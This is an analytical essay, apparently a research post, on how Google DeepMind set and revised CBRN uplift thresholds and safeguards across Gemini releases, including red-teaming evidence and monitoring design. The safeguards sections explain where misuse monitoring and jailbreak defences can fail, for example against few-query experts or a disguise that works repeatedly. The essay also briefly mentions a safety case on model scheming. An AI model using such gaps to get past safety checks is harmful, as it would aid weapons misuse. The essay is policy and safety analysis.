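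To measure the effect of resources, a trial would have to vary them. Researchers could give some participants a complete laboratory and others a fixed budget and a catalog of harmless supplies, then randomly give half of each group a language model. They could then compare how much the model helped each group. This would be expensive, because detecting a gap between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. Active Site planned for about 150 participants, so an equivalent trial would need about 600.

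### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, proposed a more standardized test, the threshold exceedance framework. Before testing, developers using it must decide who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the test covers, and how much improvement counts as material.

The definition of a non-expert has a lower and an upper limit. In biology, participants must have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. Gupta and colleagues argue that people below the lower limit couldn't act on a model's guidance and that people above the upper limit already know enough to plan an attack. They set no lower limit for nuclear weapons, because ordinary courses teach little that would help.

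Gupta and colleagues tried the framework in a study of an unreleased model. The 527 participants wrote plans for imagined attacks. One group had only the internet, and another could use the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

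Uplift counts as material if at least one score shows a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale. That score must improve this much both for plans written with the model and for plans revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and in follow-up testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The standard is quite demanding for a safety test. A real attacker needs a model's help with only one of the two tasks, writing a plan or revising one. A tenth of the scale is also a large increase when the score is a probability of mass casualties. A model that raised that probability from 1 to 9 percent would make success nine times as likely but would not count as giving material uplift on that measure.

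The framework addresses part of the mismatch between skill and resources. Participants had to plan how to obtain materials, equipment and helpers, a step that Active Site's trial left out. They also had to work within a budget of $7,500 for the lone attacker in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, or $75,000 for the smuggler in the nuclear scenario. A developer that used the framework could therefore describe its attacker's resources more precisely than Google does.

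Each kind of weapon had only one budget, so the study can't show whether a model helps poorer attackers more than richer ones. Comparing the nuclear scenario with the others doesn't solve this, because the attacker's aim and the participants' education differed too. The budgets were also hypothetical, so nobody had to buy anything, and the specialists had to estimate whether each plan would work.

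Gupta and colleagues also tend to treat resources and skill as interchangeable. When they compare their criteria with company policies, they place Google's "medium resourced" wording alongside their own requirement that the attacker be a non-expert. Their kind of study could separate the two fairly easily by giving some participants a budget of $7,500 and others $200,000 for the same imagined attack, without equipping a laboratory.

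## The alert threshold and the release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

These tests take time and leave doubt, and developers keep building new models in the meantime. Google uses its alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare safeguards. In the summer of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first Gemini model to cross the CBRN alert threshold. Google released it with extra safeguards while still unsure whether it had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself.

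### How the early-warning rule works

The rule depends on models improving gradually. According to the May 9 edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL. A sudden jump in capability would invalidate this assumption, so Google also tests any model that seems far more capable than its predecessors.

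In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" rose sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. Effective compute combines model size, training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements into one measure. Google estimated that a sixfold rise would roughly correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

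The tests had to be easy enough for a model to pass while it was still at least one interval short of the CCL. For example, if models reach the CCL at 36 units of effective compute, a model must pass the warning tests by the time it reaches 6 units. If it fails them at 5 units, the next tests come at 30 units, which is still below 36.

Google originally called the warning line a "pass" condition, which was awkward because passing was a bad result. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind renamed it the alert threshold, dropped both numbers, and wrote only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". The table shows how the rule has changed.

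| Version | When Google tests | What follows if a model crosses the line | Putting work on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (as an aim) | A response plan | Google "would" pause deployment or development, or add other protocols, if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | Regularly, and after an exceptional rise in capabilities | A response plan, which governance bodies approve | The plan "may" include a pause if readily available safeguards might not be enough |
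| 3.0 | Before a new model's first release outside the company, and after material gains | A response plan, which may add further tests if the CCL is distant | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 | As in 3.0, if the gains could undermine the case for accepting the risk | A response plan, which may move the alert threshold if the CCL is distant | Not mentioned |

### The missing sentence about pauses

Even version 1.0 did not commit Google to stopping. It said that if a model crossed the threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause or add protocols such as more precise tests. Version 2.0 weakened "would" to "may" in that sentence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and version 3.1 omit the sentence without explaining why.

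The omission matters more for development than for release. Google's governance body must still approve the release of any model at the CCL, so it can hold a model back by refusing. But for further development of a model at the CBRN level, the current rules require only adequate security for the weights. They don't mention pausing the training of a model that has crossed the alert threshold.

The option to move the threshold is more debatable. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind allows this if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This makes sense if an alert goes off much too early, because every later model will set it off too, and Google will no longer be able to use it to detect when the danger has grown. But a company that wants to release a model could also move the threshold each time a model crosses it.

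An honest estimate of the model's distance from the CCL should prevent this. Under version 3.1, however, the alert threshold may draw on expert assessments as well as test results, so the same experts could end up setting the threshold, judging how far the model is from the CCL, and deciding whether to move the threshold.

Google also seems to want a smaller gap between its alert thresholds and the CCLs than before. In May 2025, it described the thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs, but the glossary in version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier". A smaller gap produces fewer false alarms but leaves less time to prepare.

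### Below the alert, at the alert, or possibly at the CCL

A model can cross the alert threshold without having reached the CCL. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that it adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and threat modeling. If the evidence can't exclude the CCL, the company designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL". A model that Google hasn't concluded is at the CCL can therefore be below the alert threshold, above it with the CCL ruled out, or above it with the CCL not ruled out.

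| State | What Google believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Below the alert | Neither this model nor any developed before the next tests will reach the CCL | Continues regular testing and ordinary safeguards |
| At the alert, with the CCL ruled out | This model has not reached the CCL, but one may soon | Draws up a response plan, such as more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| "Cannot rule out" the CCL | This model may already have reached the CCL | Applies safeguards accordingly |

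Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CCL is at 100 points, that models gain at most 20 points between tests, and that each measurement may be off by 15 points either way. The alert threshold should then be at 65. A model that scores 60 has a true level of at most 75, so its successor will stay below 100. A model that scores 75 has a true level of at most 90, so it has not reached the CCL, but its successor might. A model that scores 90 could have a true level of 105, so Google can't rule out that it has reached the CCL.

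Whether Google can rule out the CCL depends on the uncertainty of its tests as well as the model's score. If the CCL were set at 100 points and measurements could be off by 30, Google could not rule it out for any model that scored 70 or more. Google publishes no such scale for CBRN, where the decision rests on expert judgment, but there too, more accurate tests can let it clear a model that it could not clear with less accurate ones.

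The framework has no separate rule for a model in the "cannot rule out" state. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 cover only models that the assessment indicates have reached a CCL and those it indicates have not. Google's stated practice is therefore more cautious than its written rules require.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro stays below the CBRN alert

Deep Think's predecessor was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety testing. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared the omission with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including tests of dangerous capabilities. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson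 told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

Google DeepMind published the first edition of the model card on April 16, leaving the dangerous-capability results for a further report that was "coming soon". Experts thought the card contained too little information to assess the model's risks, according to Gülen (2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

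The criticism continued into the summer. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter published by the activist group PauseAI in which the lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

In the May 9 edition, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro might lower barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages of some CBRN attacks. The model offered "incremental uplift" over web search by gathering scattered procedures and filling in gaps. But it did not consistently or completely get users through the key bottlenecks, and Gemini 2.0 could already provide many of the same answers. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL or even the CBRN alert threshold.

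Because the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, Google did not repeat the CBRN tests when it updated the model in early May. It repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, because the March version had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattack uplift. The response plan for cyberattacks also called for more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

### The evidence on Deep Think

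Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once and spends longer on each problem. It scored 34.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, compared with 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Deep Think model card of August 1, 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it had run its full set of safety evaluations because of "exceptional differences" between the two models. It ran them without the safeguards it later added.

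The table compares the CBRN evidence on the two models.

| Evidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | Higher scores than earlier Gemini models | Higher scores again on every benchmark shown |
| Open-ended answers | Often more detailed and accurate than before, and some potentially actionable | Often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than before, and some potentially actionable and realistic |
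| Progress through bottlenecks | Not consistent or complete | Not consistent or complete |
| In-depth expert red-teaming | None reported | Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack |
| CBRN alert threshold | Not reached | Reached |
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Not reached | More evaluation needed |

The descriptions of how the two models handled open-ended questions are almost the same. Specialists asked Deep Think these questions in biology, radiology and nuclear science, while outside testers covered chemistry. The specialists' findings alone would hardly explain why one model crossed the alert threshold and the other did not.

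The main difference was the red-teaming. Eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through specific attack scenarios, which Google had chosen using early signs from its regular tests. They examined every stage according to what a low-resourced actor would need. Google then asked them how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Google cited this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert.

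This evidence consists of estimates from fifteen people, and nobody compared how attackers performed with and without the model. Google published none of the numbers, so readers can't tell whether "substantial" meant the chance of success was 1.5 times or ten times as high.

Uplift in only some parts of an attack is also hard to interpret. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting past a bottleneck where the model is no help, the whole attack has at most a 1 percent chance of success, however much the model helps elsewhere. But if the model helps with the hardest step, that alone could matter a great deal.

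Google also did not report a similar exercise for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the apparent change between the two models may have come from better testing. Google partly acknowledged this when it wrote that its evolving process had improved its ability to identify uplift. The cause makes little difference for safety, since the danger exists either way, but the possibility of better testing makes the alert weaker evidence of a sudden leap in the model itself.

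In interim results, the outside testers found that Deep Think was better at planning and at breaking down complex questions, and that its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on. They also found that some answers contained errors or inconsistencies that only an expert would notice.

Those errors are weaker evidence that the model falls short of the CCL if "low-resourced" actors include trained scientists with little money, who could correct the errors.

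### An uncertain verdict

Google decided that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. It wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself, and that it needed to do more evaluation. It later concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

The alert threshold was easy to confuse with the CCL. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* described the alert as meaning that the model could significantly help low-resourced actors develop weapons of mass destruction, which is closer to a description of the CCL. The alert meant that a model might reach the CCL before the next assessment. Google was also unsure whether Deep Think had already reached it.

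The case also tested the assumption of gradual progress. In the May 9 card, Google wrote that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN CCL. Less than three months later, it could not rule out that Deep Think had. Google had assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro as below the alert threshold, and there was no intermediate model to serve as a warning.

The May prediction was correct, but the safety buffer left Google little time. The rule to test exceptional models outside the regular schedule protected Google. The effective-compute interval in version 1.0 might not have prompted a test, because part of Deep Think's ability comes from extra computing while it answers rather than from a larger training run. The three-month limit on fine-tuning probably would have prompted one.

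### What the alert changed

Version 2.0, which applied at the time, required a safety case only for models that had reached a CCL. Google prepared one for Deep Think anyway, although it was uncertain whether the model had reached one. The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal Google DeepMind body that also makes release decisions, reviewed the safety case before launch.

The safeguards started from threat models that Google's experts and outside partners had developed for low-resourced actors. For each kind of attack, they identified the bottlenecks, the steps that are both highly complex and crucial to success. Google then added several layers of protection:

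- **Blocking:** The model and the software around it withhold answers that would materially help with an attack.
- **Rate limits:** A cap on use makes it slower to extract harmful information.
- **Monitoring:** An automated system flags possible misuse, and people, including CBRN specialists, review what it flags.
- **Account enforcement:** After human review, Google may disable accounts in the worst cases.
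- **Red-teaming:** Testers keep looking for ways around the safeguards, including jailbreaks that work on many kinds of question.

Google argued that building such a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with a model, which gives the company many chances to notice. Suppose reviewers have a 5 percent chance of catching each harmful exchange. They would have a 92 percent chance of catching an attacker who needs 50 exchanges, but only a 23 percent chance of catching one who needs five. This calculation assumes the chances are independent. In practice, a disguise that works once will probably work again, so the real benefit of repeated chances is smaller.

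This defense is suited to stopping the attacker in Google's definition. An untrained person with few resources needs help with many steps, so they have to ask a lot of questions. An expert stuck on a single hard problem may need only a few answers, so monitoring is much less likely to catch them in time.

The monitoring also runs "offline", meaning it examines exchanges after they take place. This allows Google to use slower and more powerful methods, but an attacker may already have the answer by the time a reviewer sees it. The blocking therefore has to stop the most dangerous single answers, while the monitoring is better suited to long campaigns.

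### What the alert did not change

The alert did not stop the release. Google did not need to raise its security, because its protection of model weights already met RAND's security level 2, which Google recommended for the CBRN uplift threshold. Version 2.0 mentioned a pause only for cases where readily available safeguards might not be enough, and Google judged that its safeguards addressed the risks.

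At launch, only Google AI Ultra subscribers could use Deep Think, with a fixed number of prompts a day, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). 9to5Google reported that the limit would be "a few prompts" daily. The subscription cost $249.99 a month in the United States. Google planned to give trusted testers access through its API in the following weeks.

The price would not have kept out every low-resourced attacker. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the imagined lone attacker had $7,500, enough for 30 months of the subscription. The daily limit was probably a bigger obstacle, because it slowed anyone who needed to ask many questions or try many jailbreaks.

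These limits also make it debatable whether version 2.0 required a review. It required approval of the safety case before "general availability", defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Google could have argued that an expensive service with a daily cap did not qualify, but it reviewed the safety case anyway.

Google also gave a small group of mathematicians and academics a slower version, which had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the public version reached bronze. The model card contains no separate CBRN result for the gold-medal version. A small group of known users poses little risk of misuse, but because this version reasons for hours, it might have come closer to the CCL than the one Google tested.

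### Was this precaution?

The release was arguably justified. Google added safeguards without waiting for proof that Deep Think had reached the CCL. It disclosed its uncertainty on launch day, whereas it had published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks late. Holding the model back until the question was settled would have deprived paying users of a useful tool and, if the safeguards worked, added little safety.

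Outsiders could not check that condition, because Google published neither the safety case nor any results from red-teaming its safeguards, such as how often jailbreaks succeeded. It also withheld its threat models "to prevent misuse". Version 2.0 defines a safety case as an assessable argument, but the only assessor Google named for this one was its own council, which also decided whether to release the model.

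The alert also did not oblige Google to inform anyone else. Under version 2.0, Google aimed to share information with governments only if a model had reached a CCL and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A model that might have reached the CCL, and that Google believed it had made safe, did not meet that condition.

Google has been more open about the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. It published a safety case arguing that its models were incapable of scheming. Because the safety case was public, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) could examine it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

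The comparison is not entirely fair to Google. An argument that a model lacks an ability gives attackers little they can use, but the Deep Think case relied on safeguards, so publishing all of it could have shown attackers what they needed to defeat. That is a good reason to withhold the scenarios and the filter details, but not the number of testers who attacked the safeguards, their success rate, or the experts' average estimate of uplift. Google could also have let outside specialists read the full case in confidence and publish their conclusion.

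*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the rule itself. It argues that developers may acknowledge serious evidence that falls short of a high threshold without strengthening their protections enough. It proposes earlier triggers tied to particular bottlenecks and to measurements such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction a model needs.

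Deep Think is partly a counterexample, because Google added safeguards in response to evidence short of the CCL. But the framework did not specify which safeguards an alert should bring, and Google could have done little more than extra testing, as the rule allowed for models still far from the CCL. Google had already asked its experts to estimate how much time the model would save an attacker, which resembles the essay's recommendation to measure time. Google could have used such estimates as a trigger by stating in advance how much time saved would require a safety case.

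## Release decisions after the rewording

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, less than four months after Deep Think. It was the first major Gemini model that the company judged under version 3.0 of the framework. Google DeepMind found that the model had not reached CBRN uplift level 1, or even the alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed. It also wrote that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical capability level (CCL). Google still kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro.

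### The CBRN evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro did as well as Deep Think or better on multiple-choice tests. Its LAB-Bench scores rose by a statistically significant amount, most notably on questions about cloning DNA, but its score on the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly.

The model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that low- to medium-resourced attackers would need. In red-teaming, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and also found minimal uplift for all four kinds of weapon. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the benefit was mostly the time saved by having public information collected in one place. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information.

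The nuclear result depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing a model with the web is the right way to measure what the model adds, but only if the attacker could have carried out the same web search. If specialists wrote the web-only summaries that Google's red-teamers used, the summaries may include more than a novice would have found, and the test would then understate a novice's uplift.

Outside specialists who tested chemical and biological risks found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but that its help to less trained users was minimal and sometimes negative. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest grade on a four-step scale. Google DeepMind considered these findings consistent with its own results. It also took into account early results from the Active Site laboratory trial.

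A rule based on resources does not separate trained users, who benefited, from novices, who did not, because either may have little money. Google's conclusion covers both groups, so it rests on the judgment that saving a trained person time is not enough to reach the threshold.

### Does saving time add expected harm?

That judgment is open to question, because people are more likely to finish a project that takes less effort. Righetti estimated for GovAI that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. On that assumption, a model that halved the effort of a whole attack would double the number of people who carried on to the end, even if all the information it provided was available elsewhere.

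But the time saved may be a small part of the total effort. If reading and planning take up 10 percent of an attacker's effort and a model halves that part, the total falls by 5 percent, and the number of people who persist rises by only about 5 percent. Google's judgment is reasonable if the savings it found were of this kind, and the red-teamers' description suggests they were. Its judgment would be much weaker if the model also spared attackers months of failed experiments. Settling the question would require an estimate of the hours or months saved, which Google did not publish.

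### Why did the verdict change?

Version 3.0 changed the definition in two ways that push in opposite directions. Adding "medium" resourced actors makes the level easier to reach, while requiring additional expected harm at severe scale can make it harder. The wider set of attackers therefore cannot explain why a newer model got a lower verdict. Something else must have outweighed it, and there are three main candidates:

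- **Better measurement:** Improved tests showed that the models gave attackers less help than the earlier tests had suggested.
- **A higher bar:** The same amount of help no longer counted as enough.
- **A real difference between the models:** Gemini 3 Pro was less useful to an attacker than Deep Think.

The published scores suggest that Deep Think is not more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, although it could be in principle, because it uses much more computing power on each answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly three points above Deep Think, and matched or beat Deep Think on the biology tests.

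The next model provides stronger evidence. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the February model card, the company tested the model mainly in its Deep Think mode, and it too stayed below the CBRN alert threshold. A newer model using the same kind of extended reasoning is unlikely to have been less capable than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google also changed its mind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think itself, which a difference between models could not explain.

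Better measurement is the most plausible explanation for the revised verdict on Deep Think. In August 2025, the experts who tested it could not agree on how likely an attacker was to succeed without the model, so a closer look might well have reduced the uncertainty. Google attributed the new verdict to "subsequent analysis" but did not publish that analysis or say whether it had applied the version 2.0 definition or the new one.

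Google's explanation for Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to describing a higher bar. Google DeepMind wrote that the model was below the alert threshold under the updated framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It attributed this result to the framework and did not suggest that the model was weaker. "Calibrated" implies that the old threshold was too sensitive. That may be true, but correcting an oversensitive threshold still means raising it.

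Google's treatment of time savings also suggests that the bar rose. Estimates of time saved had contributed to the Deep Think alert. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, time savings were the main uplift Google found, but it judged them insufficient.

An outsider would need to see each model judged under each version of the threshold to separate the effect of measurement from the effect of the threshold's wording. Google has published only half of those results.

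| | Alert threshold under version 2.0 | Alert threshold under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | No result given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No result given | Not reached |

Google changed the definition, the alert threshold and the tests between the two published results, so the evidence is not enough to determine how much each change mattered. It does make it unlikely that the results differ mainly because of a real difference between the models. Judging Deep Think by the new alert threshold would have helped most to explain the difference in results, and Google already had much of the evidence needed to do so.

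Version 3.0 introduced the same phrase about severe harm in cybersecurity, which makes that domain a useful comparison. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 more realistic ones. Google cited the latter result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. The rewording therefore did not lower every verdict. Readers could also follow the reasoning, since Google gave scores for successive models on the same test. For CBRN, Google gave benchmark scores but no numbers from the more important red-teaming.

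Google published the new definition only seven weeks after a model crossed the alert threshold under the old one, which invites suspicion. There are reasons to doubt that Google was trying to make releases easier: Deep Think was already on sale, Google disclosed both results, and it kept safeguards that the new result did not require. Expected harm is also a better measure of danger than one attacker's ability. But a company that changes a threshold soon after crossing it should show what the result would have been under the old definition, and Google did not.

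*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgment with little external accountability. The criticism concerns version 3.1 of the framework, but it also bears on this case. Google allows for outside involvement "as needed" but does not specify when it would seek such help, what information it would share, who can block a release, or what happens if internal teams disagree. An outside reviewer with access to the Deep Think analysis could have established which definition Google used without revealing any attack scenario.

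### Safeguards as a choice

Version 3.0 does not require special CBRN safeguards for a model below the alert threshold. Google described the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as precautionary. They included filtering users' queries and training the model to follow safety guidelines, and internal and external red teams tried to break them.

Google's rule for the model's answers resembles its test for uplift. The model should refuse to help with an attack "in a concrete way", but may give information that is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Students and researchers can therefore still ask ordinary questions. The benefit the testers found was the time saved by having the model collect public information, and the safeguards do little about this unless the collected answer is concrete enough to block.

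The lower verdict changed whether Google's rules required these protections more than it changed the protections themselves. Google had written a safety case for Deep Think. For Gemini 3 Pro, it only needed to find that the model had reached no CCL, and the model's report mentions approval through internal decision-making but no safety case. Because the safeguards were now voluntary, Google could drop one without breaking its own rules.

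### The record since Gemini 3 Pro

The table shows how Google judged later models against the CBRN CCL, its alert threshold, and the lower tracked capability level (TCL) that version 3.1 introduced in April 2026.

| Model | Date of card or report | Framework version | CBRN result | What this meant for the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | Below the alert threshold | Safeguards kept as a precaution |
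| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | Below the alert threshold, including in Deep Think mode | Safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | May and July 2026 | 3.1 | No separate result; Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | No full CBRN assessment of their own |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.1 | No separate result; Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safeguards strengthened against jailbreaks |
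| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 3.1 | Alert threshold reached; TCL and CCL ruled out | Updated safeguards |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio | August 2026 | 3.1 | No separate result; Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash | No full CBRN assessment of its own |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.1 | No separate result; Google relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash | No full CBRN assessment of its own |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 3.1 | CCL and TCL assessed separately in Google's safety report | Vetted cyber defenders received it first |
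| Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon | No card in Google's index on November 23, 2026 | – | No result in the index | Carbon open only to selected users at first |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the CCL than its one-word result suggests. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable". Three months later, Google DeepMind called Gemini 3.1 Pro's information "highly accurate and actionable". It stayed below the CCL because its instructions for critical stages of an attack were still not novel, complete or detailed enough.

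That judgment depends entirely on the critical stages. If they are the only gap left, the next improvement could matter a great deal. Google published less evidence for this verdict than for the previous one. The card has two sentences on the CBRN findings and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more on its evaluations. In July 2026, that report was still the only full one listed on Google DeepMind's safety page.

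### How quick releases avoid a full assessment

Google released several models in 2026 without giving each a full CBRN assessment. Google requires one before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it uses a "material capability change assessment" to decide whether to repeat the work:

1. After a round of post-training, the stage that adapts a model once its main training is over, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
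2. If the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, Google asks whether the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It may run lighter versions of its early warning tests to find out.
3. If the gain could do so, Google carries out another full assessment.

Google may also apply the check to models that are not at the frontier, which covers smaller and cheaper ones.

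Comparing each version with the last one assessed, rather than the last one released, is an important protection against small gains adding up without an assessment. Suppose a gain of 10 points counts as material and each release adds 6. If each release were compared only with the one before it, none would ever trigger an assessment, however far the scores climbed. The second release after an assessment would be 12 points ahead of the last assessed model, so comparing those two would trigger another assessment.

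Google used the check in this way for the Flash models, which are built to be faster and cheaper than the Pro models. In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind acknowledged that the model excelled at coding and at acting as an agent, but found no meaningful new capabilities or material gains relevant to the framework compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL. It had already relied on Gemini 3 Pro's assessment in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, and took the same approach in *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*.

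The reasoning was less convincing by July. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind again compared the new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro and again found no material gain in the framework's domains. But Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, compared with 12 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did far better on a test of professional knowledge work.

Google writes in version 3.1 that assessing risk "will necessarily involve" abilities that cut across domains, including agency, tool use and reasoning. Better coding does not by itself help anyone build a weapon, but a model that can manage long projects might help an attacker plan one, even if its knowledge of biology has not improved. Evaluators who treat such gains as only coding progress could miss this risk.

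Google strengthened Gemini 3.6 Flash's CBRN safeguards against jailbreaks. This reduces the danger if the check was wrong, but it is not evidence that the check was accurate.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash crosses the alert threshold

The next model in the series did get a full assessment. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026), expert red-teamers found that the model offered a modest improvement over the web. Some of them obtained accurate and actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google therefore decided that the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold, more than a year after Deep Think reached it under the older rules.

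Google said it could rule out the CCL "with reasonable confidence" because the average red-teaming score was modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

An average can hide the result that matters most. If two of ten experts rate the model's help 9 out of 10 and the other eight rate it 3, the average is only 4.2, even though two experts got nearly everything they wanted. The average is a suitable measure if each attacker works alone and asks only once, but it is misleading if attackers keep trying or if the few who succeed tell others how they did it.

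The need for expert steering again raises the question of who the low to medium resourced actors are. It is a real obstacle for a poor novice, but a trained scientist with little money could provide the steering, as could a modestly funded group with one trained member. Such a group seems close to the ordinary meaning of "medium resourced". Google's second reason is convincing only if the definition excludes such people or if they are too rare to add much expected harm. Google may have considered this in its scenarios, but the card gives neither the attackers' profiles nor the scores.

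### The first published TCL result

The same card contains Google's first published result for the CBRN TCL, which covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google also ruled out that the model had reached this level. It wrote that the model was strong in some areas of theory but lacked the expert knowledge and "actionable depth" needed to complete the attacks Google had prioritized.

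This looks odd because the TCL is supposed to be lower than the CCL. A model that might soon help with severe attacks should presumably already be able to help with lesser ones. On a single scale, with the CCL at 100 and the alert threshold at 90, a model at 92 would set off the alert. It could do so without reaching the TCL only if the TCL were above 92, which would put it close to the CCL.

The result has several possible explanations. The two levels may use different scenarios, so a model can do well on one set and poorly on the other. Lesser attacks may also be easier to carry out without AI, so a model would add less to them. Or Google may have set the alert threshold well below the TCL because it expects rapid progress. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is consistent with this last explanation, since it describes an alert threshold as an early indicator and a TCL as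 a capability threshold in its own right. But a large gap fits badly with Google's glossary, which places alert thresholds only "marginally" before the CCLs.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the TCL and the CCL involve different scenarios. Otherwise, it is hard to see how some experts could get actionable information for every stage of both CCL scenarios while the model lacked the depth to complete the attacks relevant to the TCL. If so, a model could reach the CCL without first reaching the TCL.

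The TCL has had little visible effect on releases so far, and its extra requirements did not apply to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), published later that month, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached the TCL either. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not include this result because Google published the card two months before the TCL existed.

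### A wider release than Deep Think's

Two models have now crossed a CBRN alert threshold, and Google released them very differently, which matters a great deal for an attacker with little money. Google first offered Deep Think to subscribers on an expensive plan with a daily prompt limit. It offered Gemini 3.7 Flash to developers through its API at an introductory price of $3.75 per million output tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and also included the model in several products for businesses and developers.

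The wider release is consistent with Google's rules. Before launch, Google had ruled out that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the CCL, which it could not do for Deep Think. Version 3.1 requires a response plan for a model at the alert threshold, but not a limited release. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* said the model came with updated safeguards against CBRN misuse that still allowed beneficial uses.

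Those safeguards now matter more because price and usage limits no longer do much to slow an attacker. Google lists jailbreak resistance as a known limitation of the model and says it is still working on it. The card does not describe what changed in the safeguards or how often testers got around them.

### What an alert does to the next release

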